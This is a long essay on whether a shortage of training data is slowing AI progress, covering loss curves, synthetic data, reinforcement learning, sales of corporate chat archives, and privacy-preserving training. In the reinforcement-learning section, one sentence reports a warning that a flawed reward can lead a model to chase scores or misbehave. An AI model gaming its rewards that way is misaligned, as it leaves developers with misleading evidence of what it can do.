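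Some experimental evidence suggests that returns don't always diminish from the start. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained a small model on images and recordings of digits. One task was to add the digit in an image to the digit in a recording and give the last digit of the sum, so the model needed both. It did no better than chance until it had about 2,900 matched pairs and had seen about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. Unmatched images and recordings did not help with this task. This was a toy problem, though, and returns diminished as usual once the model passed the threshold.

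To decide between the two views, researchers would need to test models on whole jobs. They could take models of increasing ability and replace some of their ordinary training text with records from one poorly covered occupation, keeping compute fixed. They would then count the jobs each model completes to a professional standard and measure how much human help it still needs. If Depue is right, the records should add more completed jobs in the stronger models. If stronger models gain less, or can manage the missing steps without the records, the diminishing-returns view is the better guide.

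Depue also predicts that today's best models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for those tasks. Training a model on comparable accounting data would test this directly. The experiments above can't settle it because they measure loss or scores on short tests, mostly in small models.

Depue also notes that data companies' revenues are rising as demand shifts to specialised expert work. This is weaker evidence, since developers might be paying more for such data only because they have already used the cheaper alternatives.

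## Whether a shortage of data has slowed progress

If useful text were nearly used up and nothing had replaced it, the loss of new models should be falling more slowly each year. The corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose a model's penalties for limited size and limited data start out equal, and compute grows fivefold a year. If the dataset grows along with the model, the two penalties together shrink by about 25% a year. If the dataset stays fixed and all the extra compute goes into bigger models, they shrink by 21% in the first year, 16% in the second and 11% in the third.

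A shortage would therefore take several years to become obvious. Loss should fall by less each year even when data is plentiful, because the penalty shrinks each year by a quarter of its remaining size. So a slowdown alone would be weak evidence of a shortage. A sharp acceleration would be much harder to explain if developers had run short of text and found nothing to replace it.

### Two published loss curves

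The largest AI companies rarely publish their models' loss. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Each was tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, was 0.904 for GPT-4o, from 2024, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If these are natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's explanation, the typical probability these models gave to the correct next token was 40%, 47% and 48%, respectively.

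METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The later rate is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the earlier rate, the fall between February and November 2026 would have taken more than five years.

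Anthropic answered with its own loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

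Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own code and their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not show that its models predict code better than OpenAI's. Repetitive code is easier for any model to predict than varied code, and a loss of 0.8 per token is the same as 0.2 per character if tokens average four characters. Changing the units also changes the size of a yearly fall, but not the ratio between an earlier and a later rate within one curve.

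On that basis, Anthropic's acceleration is much weaker. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from April to November 2026, counting the unreleased model. That model accounts for nearly half of the later fall, and some of the speedup may come from the dates, because a released model has usually existed for a while before its release. Techkoll reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

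### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

OpenAI's perplexity curve barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). At the end of 2025, that could have been cited as evidence of a data shortage. But the curve began to fall with GPT-5.3, and the web's growth can't explain the improvement, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock of public text grows by 10% a year at most.

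More compute is the simplest possible explanation, but also the least informative about data, because a bigger model has a lower loss even when it trains on the same text. OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute instead of dates.

Compute seems less important at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use 18 trillion tokens, under a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of web text worth using. But at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, it would use 106 trillion, so the compute figure isn't enough to tell how much text Anthropic uses. It does show that leading models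 can keep improving without the vast training runs that Epoch AI's forecast assumed for 2028.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, which let developers get more from each unit of compute. If that is right, text could still be scarce, but developers would be getting more from the text they have. Better use of data would have a similar effect, and Patel and Han's small experiments suggest that choosing better pages can matter more than improving the model. OpenAI may also have found new data, such as licensed text or closed code archives. Only this would be direct evidence that useful data had remained uncollected, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the new data contributed.

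The sudden change of pace is easiest to explain as a backlog of research and computing power. The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used the computing power it had built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are also long enough for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

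Anthropic's curve supports the backlog explanation. Both companies could crawl the same public web, so if a lack of text had held OpenAI back between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic should have stalled for as long. Instead, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250 in about three years, with a pause between mid-2024 and early 2025. OpenAI also overcame its obstacle without a larger internet to train on. The comparison can't rule out that OpenAI lacked some particular kind of data, and gw does not say what went wrong with OpenAI's pretraining.

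A company's loss curve can also stay flat because the company released several models from one round of pretraining, without having tried and failed to lower the loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, and GPT-4o and o1 both had 0.904. The developers probably built the later models in each group on the same base model as the first, or nearly the same one.

### Whether the code sample is misleading

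The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. One possible cause is the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If a program costs a model 900 units of loss in total and the old tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new tokenizer splits it into only 900, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the program equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

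OpenAI also concedes that its sample is small, which makes each value less precise. But every model was tested on the same code, so the differences between models are more reliable than the values themselves.

Ord's stronger objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code might fall much faster than their loss on anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested something close to this on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using code, web text and a mixture of other material, all produced after the models were trained. Models that predicted code well also tended to predict the other two well, though the match was looser for individual datasets. This is good evidence that a code sample can stand in for text in general. But the models were all open, so a company with closed models that had shifted its training sharply towards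 code could still be an exception.

### Training on text written by models

Synthetic data is one way to lower loss without more human writing. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan said it still needs a great deal of compute, as do experiments and reinforcement learning.

The usual objection is that a model can't add information it never had. Information theory has an exact version of this, called the data processing inequality. Let W be the world, D the human data about it, and S the text a model writes after training only on D. Then

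$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has seen no record of last week's flood can't report the water level, however many articles it writes.

However, the inequality compares synthetic text with everything in the human data, and no model learns all of that. Rewriting a page can help a model learn facts it would otherwise have missed. *Kimi K2* describes a test in which Moonshot AI trained a model on either the original text or rewordings of it, then asked it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewordings, although the rewordings contained no new facts.

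Rewriting can also pass knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one, because the strong model may add information that was not on the original page. This helps developers who are catching up, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from.

Checking a model's output can add information that the model did not have. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a difficult task and cannot predict which will work, and one passes a thorough set of tests. Identifying that program supplies up to log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information, and training on the program teaches the model something that its own unfiltered output would not. If the check is a laboratory experiment or a measurement, the information comes from the physical world.

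A proof checker is a less obvious case, because a correct proof follows from axioms the model already has and so, in the strict sense, adds no information about the world. Checked proofs can still improve a model's mathematics, because deductions take work, which the inequality doesn't measure. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but someone who has to find them still learns something from being told. Checked proofs can't supply observations such as last week's water level.

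When models are trained on text written by other models, errors can build up without checks or fresh data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. They called the resulting decline model collapse. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

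When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence in 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. The next model then has no example to learn from, and later generations can't recover the fact. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

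Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the original experiment was unlike what developers do, because it threw away most of the old data each time. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding synthetic data to what was already there. For linear regression, a simple statistical model that they could analyse exactly, the test error after n generations is

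$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of new examples per generation. After ten generations, the error is ten times its first-generation level if new data replaces the old, but 1.55 times that level if new data is added to the old. With added data, the error can never exceed 1.64 times its first-generation level. In the paper's experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, loss rose with each generation when new data replaced the old and stayed about level when it was added.

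Developers still have their old web crawls, so their situation is closer to adding synthetic text to existing data than to replacing that data. But adding text makes the training set larger each time, which accounts for some of its advantage. The result shows that synthetic text need not make models worse, but not that it is as good as new human writing.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the value of synthetic data more directly in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training over 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on ordinary text. Training only on synthetic textbooks, which a model wrote from scratch, gave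 notably higher loss in many areas. One round of training on rewritten text showed no sign of model collapse, but mixtures that included the textbooks showed some of the expected pattern.

Synthetic text therefore seems to extend the supply of human writing without replacing it. Rewriting requires pages that people have already written, so it does not help with subjects no one has written about.

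### Reinforcement learning as a substitute

Reinforcement learning has raised models' abilities with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss although o3 was far more capable. The table gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

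| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which lets a model make better use of knowledge it already has. Ivanov estimates how much this kind of progress contributes. Among the 19 open-weight models, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a given loss, while the leading open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. This suggests that about half of the leading models' improvement came from something other than better pretraining.

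OpenAI's progress on benchmarks sped up while its loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, finds that the rate of improvement about doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suggests that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. Any shortage of text in those years did not slow the overall improvement of models.

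The faster fall in loss in 2026 has likewise not produced a matching jump in capability scores. Three METR researchers suggest in a December 2026 note that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that benchmark scores depend on both this skill and loss. Techkoll reports that the note was lightly reviewed and that METR presents the idea as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, neither loss nor benchmark scores alone can show whether a lack of data is slowing progress.

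Reinforcement learning needs a data supply of its own, made up of tasks that are hard enough and that someone can grade. In a common method, a model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same grade, there is nothing to reinforce. When a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is

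$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

When reinforcement learning compares eight attempts at the same problem, the group provides no training signal if all eight succeed or all eight fail. The chance of this is under 1% when the model succeeds on half its attempts, but 92% when it succeeds on either 99% or 1% of them. This is why reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to get a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

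Unlike a text, a task stops being useful for training once a model can reliably solve it, so developers have to keep finding or building harder ones. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan warned that a flaw in even one reward can lead a model to chase scores or misbehave. Environments take more care to prepare than web pages, so developers can't expand the supply simply by crawling the web.

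Grading is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. METR didn't test whether better data would have helped, but developers can't easily generate automatically graded practice tasks for this kind of work.

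### Subjects outside the loss record

For text and code, the record is evidence that a shortage of data has not yet stopped pretraining from improving. Public text could still be scarce, because better algorithms, more compute and synthetic data would all lower the loss even if the supply of human writing were fixed. The steep part of OpenAI's curve also covers less than a year, and a backlog of delayed research can speed up progress only once. If loss keeps falling quickly through 2027, after that research is in use, the evidence against scarcity will be stronger.

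The curves say much less about particular subjects. A test's overall loss is a weighted average,

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

where L_k is the loss on subject k and w_k is that subject's share of the test. If notes on a rare disease make up 0.1% of a test, a model could halve its loss on them from 2.0 to 1.0 and lower the overall figure by only 0.001. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, avoided this problem by measuring loss separately in 546 domains of English and code. They found that models trained on nothing beyond Common Crawl fitted many of those domains inconsistently.

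OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, so it gives no weight to medicine or turbine maintenance unless they come up in a program. Even a test that covered every public text would give no weight to a surgeon's hand movements, because nobody has recorded them.

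## Whether private data is a vast untapped supply

The claim that private data could dwarf the web rests largely on a comparison of sizes. In their Institute for Progress essay, Trask and Strahm argue as follows:

1. The largest known training set holds about 180 terabytes.
2. The world has digitised about 180 zettabytes.
3. Much of this data is accurate and valuable.
4. Developers lack it because its owners have good reasons not to share it, and better technology could change that.

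A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so on these figures the world has a billion times as much data as the largest training set. Trask and Strahm likewise write that private data is a billion times the size of GPT-4's training set. The "million" in the essay's title fits their comparison with the Internet Archive. They write that private data is a million times the size of the archive, which would put the archive at 180 petabytes. In their summary, they also use "over a million times" for training sets, which understates the ratio by a factor of a thousand.

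### What the zettabytes contain

Trask and Strahm calculated the 180 terabytes by multiplying the 30 trillion tokens Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth by six bytes per token. Villalobos and colleagues use an average of four bytes, which would give 120 terabytes. Neither rate suits the images and video in Meta's dataset.

Trask and Strahm doubt that secretive developers use 10 or 100 times more data, because that would take 10 or 100 times the compute. Compute grows in proportion to data only if the model stays the same size, since a developer can train a smaller model on more text with the same compute. This hardly matters here, because a training set ten times larger would still be a hundred-millionth of 180 zettabytes.

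The zettabyte figure is much less reliable. Trask and Strahm support it with links to an IBM article, a Cybersecurity Ventures forecast that the world would store 200 zettabytes by 2025, and an article on what data storage offers the construction industry. The figure probably comes from the market research firm IDC. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Reinsel and colleagues at IDC that the world creates, captures or replicates 33 zettabytes of new data a year. The IDC team forecast 175 zettabytes for 2025.

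If that is the origin, the 180 zettabytes are a yearly flow of data, not a stock of files that someone could buy. A shop's security camera records all year, but the shop may keep only the last month of footage, while the yearly figure includes all twelve months. IDC also counts replicated data, so a film that a thousand people stream can count a thousand times.

The IDC estimate does not separate text from images and video, so it can't show how much of the total is video, copies or short-lived machine traffic. One can still put a ceiling on what people typed. At 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person who never took a day off would type about 7 million words a year. With about five bytes to a word, all eight billion people typing at that rate would produce

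$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 7 \times 10^{6} \times 5 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ bytes}$$

That is 280 petabytes, or 1/640,000 of 180 zettabytes, so almost none of the total can be new human writing.

OpenMined's figure of less than 0.01% is correct by a wide margin, since Trask and Strahm's numbers give a share of 0.0000001%. But the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much useful text is left.

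### How much private text exists

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold a similar amount. The table compares these amounts with the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. The last row is based on the assumption that a fifth of the private text would pass a quality filter, the same share as for web text.

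| What is counted | Amount | Multiple of DeepSeek's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Trask and Strahm's total for all data | 180 zettabytes | About 1.4 billion |
| Raw text on closed platforms and in messaging apps | 2,000 trillion tokens (8 petabytes) | About 60 |
| The same text after filtering | 400 trillion tokens | About 12 |

If only text is counted, the supposed reserve of private data falls from a billion times the size of a training set to about a dozen times. That is still about four times the 100 trillion distinct tokens of web text worth using. But Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding both private sources to the indexed web would delay the point at which all the text has been used by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast.

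They also expect the private text to be less useful than its volume suggests. They think social media posts are probably much lower in quality than web pages, which would make the figure in the last row of the table too high. The text is also split among rival companies, so no developer is likely to get all of it for one training run. And the people who wrote it did not expect anyone to train AI on it, so using it would gravely violate their privacy and probably bring lawsuits.

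Meta is a partial exception to that last point, since it owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. But WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which means Meta can't simply copy them into a training set.

AI companies also collect private text from their own customers. According to OpenMined, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day by 2025. If an average prompt has 50 tokens, which is a guess, that comes to 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any disclosed training set. Many users ask for much the same thing or paste in text from the web, so the amount of new information is much smaller.

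None of these estimates covers email or companies' internal documents. Nobody seems to have a good count of those, although developers now want them more than any other private text.

### Whether accurate records are useful records

Trask and Strahm base their claim about quality on health records, financial transactions, customer databases and similar material. They argue that because organisations rely on this data to make decisions, organisations keep checking it, which nobody does for the average web page.

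The argument is good evidence that the records are accurate, but accurate records are not necessarily useful to a model. Suppose a bank gives a developer a billion correct records of card payments. A model can learn what coffee costs and when people buy it from the first few thousand. Which customer bought coffee on which morning remains hard to predict, but learning that would not help the model with anything else. Much of the data is therefore unpredictable but not instructive, like the random letters discussed earlier.

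A bank could still use the same ledger to train a fraud detector. Trask and Strahm say that even a small part of the world's private data would be extraordinarily valuable "for specialized AI applications". That claim is plausible, but it is much narrower than the suggestion that private data could bring the next leap in AI generally.

Most of the private data that developers are buying in 2026 has not been carefully checked. They are paying for office chats full of typos and wrong guesses because these show people working something out.

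### Records of how people work

Web pages usually present finished work, while a company's internal files also contain the steps that led to it, including failed attempts and requests for help. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 gives an example in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), in which four records together document a repair from start to finish. An IT support ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss possible causes on Slack, a workplace chat service. An email contains the solution, and the revision history on GitHub, where programmers store code, shows the change that fixed the problem.

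Developers want this material mainly for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some of it goes into what Gizmodo calls "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise. To build a gym from the login problem, a developer could set up a mock office with the ticket, the old code and the messages sent before the repair. An agent would look for the cause and change the code, and an automatic test would check whether employees could log in again.

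The records would supply both a realistic task and a way to grade it, which reinforcement learning needs and a web crawl rarely provides. But they are incomplete. If the engineers settled the matter on the phone, the chat leaves out the useful part. A grader that accepts only the original repair would also penalize an agent for finding a better one.

### The market in 2026

The market for these records grew quickly. In April 2026, heise's *Lucrative internal data* reported that SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, had sold almost 100 data sets for over a million dollars in total, typically at $10,000 to $100,000 each. By October it had handled more than 150 deals through a platform it opened in April, and it expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology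 Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his failed crypto company's code and expected another $15,000 for its workplace files.

Companies that were not failing have received larger offers. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, files and meeting transcripts, eight days after Warmly's sale to HubSpot became public. Warmly's founder refused this offer and similar approaches from other data firms, according to 财联社.

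| Data | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code and workplace files of failed startups, through SimpleClosure | Usually $10,000 to $100,000 | Almost 100 sales by April 2026 |
| Warmly's internal files | Up to $300,000 | Founder refused |
| Documents, emails, chats and tickets, in brokers' pitches to companies | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Offers, not completed sales |
| Spirit Airlines' emails, chats and documents | $10 million | Court approved the sale to Google in November 2026 |

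The brokers' prices come from pitches that WIRED reviewed and Newsroom America summarised in *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The pitches said that public data was exhausted and that AI labs were spending over $45 billion on private data. Salespeople have a reason to exaggerate both claims. Depue puts total spending on all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding what labs spend internally.

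Protege, another data broker, also reported growth, with at least $100 million of data deals in 2026 by August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes Protege selling data from medical labs, production studios and football leagues, so not all of this data is office chat.

Buyers have approached individuals too. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes a "data procurement worker" contacting a journalist. In August 2026, a company called Verb opened a marketplace where consumers can sell their personal data, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026).

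The archive that Spirit Airlines is selling to Google contains about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. If an email averages 200 tokens and a Teams message 20, both of which are guesses, the archive has 30 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's training set. On that estimate, Google is paying about $330 per million tokens. Buying 100 trillion tokens at that price would take 3,300 similar archives and cost $33 billion.

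Developers who buy workplace records at such prices are betting that a small amount will teach agents something they can't learn elsewhere. The records are too expensive to replace the web as a bulk supply of text. Nick Heiner, who leads gym building at the data company Surge AI, values varied, deep conversations over volume. He thinks a rich Slack archive on its own can be worth more than all the chats, emails and calendars of a company whose staff wrote little of interest.

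Real workplace data may train better agents than the alternatives, but outsiders can't check this. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has published a test comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. A useful test would train one agent in simulations built from real company archives and another in simulations of invented offices, with the same compute, and then evaluate both on work from a company neither had seen.

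### Consent and re-identification

Employees wrote these messages to colleagues, and few could have guessed that a bankruptcy court might sell them. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa says that employers should get express consent before selling workers' data, but that no US federal law bans such sales. The proceeds usually go to creditors and investors. An archive also contains messages from customers and suppliers.

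Spirit's flight attendants' union sued to stop the sale to Google, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised it. Google then agreed to leave out health records, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and agreed to let an independent assessor, whom the union would help choose, review the cleaned data. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and a judge approved the sale eight days later, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*.

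The links between records are part of what Google is buying, so removing names is not enough. According to *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026), the sale agreement requires the cleaning process to preserve "referential integrity". This means that a mechanic who becomes Employee 4127 in one email has to be Employee 4127 in every chat and calendar entry. Otherwise, an AI agent could not follow who asked for a repair and who did it.

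The same consistency makes Employee 4127 easier to identify. Suppose her colleagues wish her a happy birthday in a chat, and other messages mention her home airport and job title. With 365 birthdays, 20 airports and 30 job titles, the 219,000 possible combinations outnumber the 176,000 employee records in the archive. These three harmless details could often identify one person, and her number would then link her to everything else she wrote.

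Google's promise lowers this risk as long as only Google holds the data. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that "someone always finds an opening" when such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached. He sells protection against this kind of exposure, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

Cleaning the data more thoroughly, by blurring dates or changing job titles, would make employees harder to identify but the records less realistic. A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by using an archive only to design fictional tasks and then deleting it, though the developer would lose much of what makes real records worth buying.

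### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a complete copy of every company's files would leave out much of what employees know. An insurance clerk may know that one garage always overcharges for bumpers, and a salesman may know which customers buy only after refusing twice. They could explain this if someone asked, but it has never been anyone's job to write it down. Some skills, such as a surgeon's feel for a suture, are hard to put into words, and recording them takes cameras or sensors.

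Depue calls this missing material "the dark matter of the internet" and proposes a deliberate effort to collect it, on the scale of the Stargate data-centre project. It would begin with a census of what data exists and what is missing. Researchers would then predict what models in 2030 will still do badly and use those predictions to decide what to record now. Depue distinguishes covering subjects that nobody has recorded from getting more data on subjects that models already know.

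Some of the suggested methods are ordinary, such as licensing datasets or attaching conditions to research grants. Less conventional suggestions are for developers to buy whole companies for their data, run businesses at a loss to generate it, or persuade important firms to stop deleting old files before anyone has offered to buy them.

That last idea is cheap and would save records that no one can recreate. It would also leave more private information for thieves to steal, and European privacy law requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need. The census could easily lead collectors to gather the wrong material, because it relies on predicting what models will be bad at in four years, and models have improved very quickly.

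Depue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. To reach that from $7 billion in 2026, spending would have to nearly double every year. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that AI companies already pay professionals $100 an hour or more to help train models. The article also raises worries about job security and the future of institutional knowledge.

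Developers can't realistically replace the web by paying people to type. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens, slightly less than the stock of distinct web text worth using, and it assumes that everyone works every day of the year and types without pausing.

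At $100 an hour, $100 billion buys a billion hours of expert work. If the experts typed the whole time, they would produce about 3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's training set. Each million tokens would cost about $33,000, a hundred times the estimated price of Spirit's archive.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that paying people to write is uneconomical for general pretraining but might be valuable on a small scale for certain kinds of data. Depue's proposal is compatible with this conclusion because it is mostly about coverage. A hundred hours of interviews with insurance clerks would barely increase the token count but could contain information that no model has been trained on.

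### Training on data without handing it over

Trask and Strahm's main proposal is that owners who refuse to share data because they would lose control of it might agree if technology let them keep that control. They argue that the market for information fails because a seller hands over a copy, which the buyer can reuse and pass on, so every customer becomes a possible competitor and the price falls with each new copy.

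The sales of 2026 fit this account fairly well. A bankrupt airline can sell its archive to the highest bidder because it has no competitive position left to protect, while the founder of Warmly, whose company had a future, turned the money down.

Trask and Strahm's remedy is attribution-based control, a standard that AI systems could meet using several technologies. It requires that data owners can control which of a system's predictions their data supports, and that users can control which sources contribute to the answers they get. An owner could then earn a fee each time its data helped, much as musicians earn royalties.

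One of the building blocks is federated training, in which the model travels and the data stays put. A coordinator sends every owner the same model. Each owner trains it on its own computers and returns only the changed parameters, which the coordinator averages:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here θ_k stands for the parameters that owner k sends back, n_k is the number of examples that owner holds, and n is the total across all owners. The coordinator sends out the averaged model and the cycle repeats. The files stay with their owners, but averaging blends the contributions, so nobody can later remove one owner's influence or pay for it separately.

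FlexOlmo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps them apart. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and each data owner supplies one of the experts. A publisher, for example, would take part as follows:

1. The coordinator trains a model on public text and gives the publisher a copy.
2. The publisher adds a new expert to the copy and trains only that expert on its archive, leaving the shared parts unchanged.
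3. It sends back the trained expert and keeps the archive.
4. The coordinator combines the experts from all the owners. For each token, a router picks the experts that seem most relevant.
5. If the publisher withdraws, the coordinator removes its expert, and the rest of the model works without retraining.

The institute tested this with models of up to 37 billion parameters and seven specialised datasets that stood in for private ones. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% better on average, in relative terms, than the model trained only on public text. This is good evidence that separately trained experts can work together, but the test did not involve real companies that distrust each other. The largest of DeepSeek's V4 models also has over 40 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

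FlexOlmo also meets only part of the standard. Data owners can only keep or remove a whole expert, whereas Trask and Strahm want them to control specific predictions. Royalties would require a fair measure of how much each expert contributed to an answer. The world has more than 360 million companies, and a model can't have a separate expert for each.

Another risk is that someone with the publisher's expert might be able to extract whole articles from it, because models can memorise parts of their training text. Differential privacy guards against this by adding a controlled amount of noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. More noise gives more protection but usually a worse model.

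Secure hardware addresses the separate worry that the coordinator or a cloud company might look at the data. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can process data in a sealed area called an enclave. The chip sends the data's owner cryptographic proof of which program it is running. If the owner approves the program, the owner releases the key, and the data is decrypted only inside the enclave. The owner still has to trust the chip's maker, and the enclave doesn't stop the model from memorising its training data.

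Trask and Strahm liken the overhead of such protections to that of website encryption. This may be fair for enclaves, but they also propose homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without unscrambling it and is still far slower than ordinary computing. They acknowledge that developers have scaled the components separately but nobody has combined them into a full system. They want the US government to fund that work, as it funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, because each AI company gains more from its own advantages than from a shared network.

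Retrieval is the only approach that companies already use widely. The model looks up an owner's documents when it answers a question, but isn't trained on them. OpenAI, for instance, lets organisations connect ChatGPT to their Slack messages and Google Drive files. An organisation can disconnect its files at any time, so it keeps most of the control that Trask and Strahm want owners to have. But the documents help only that organisation's users.

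### Why firms may prefer to keep their data

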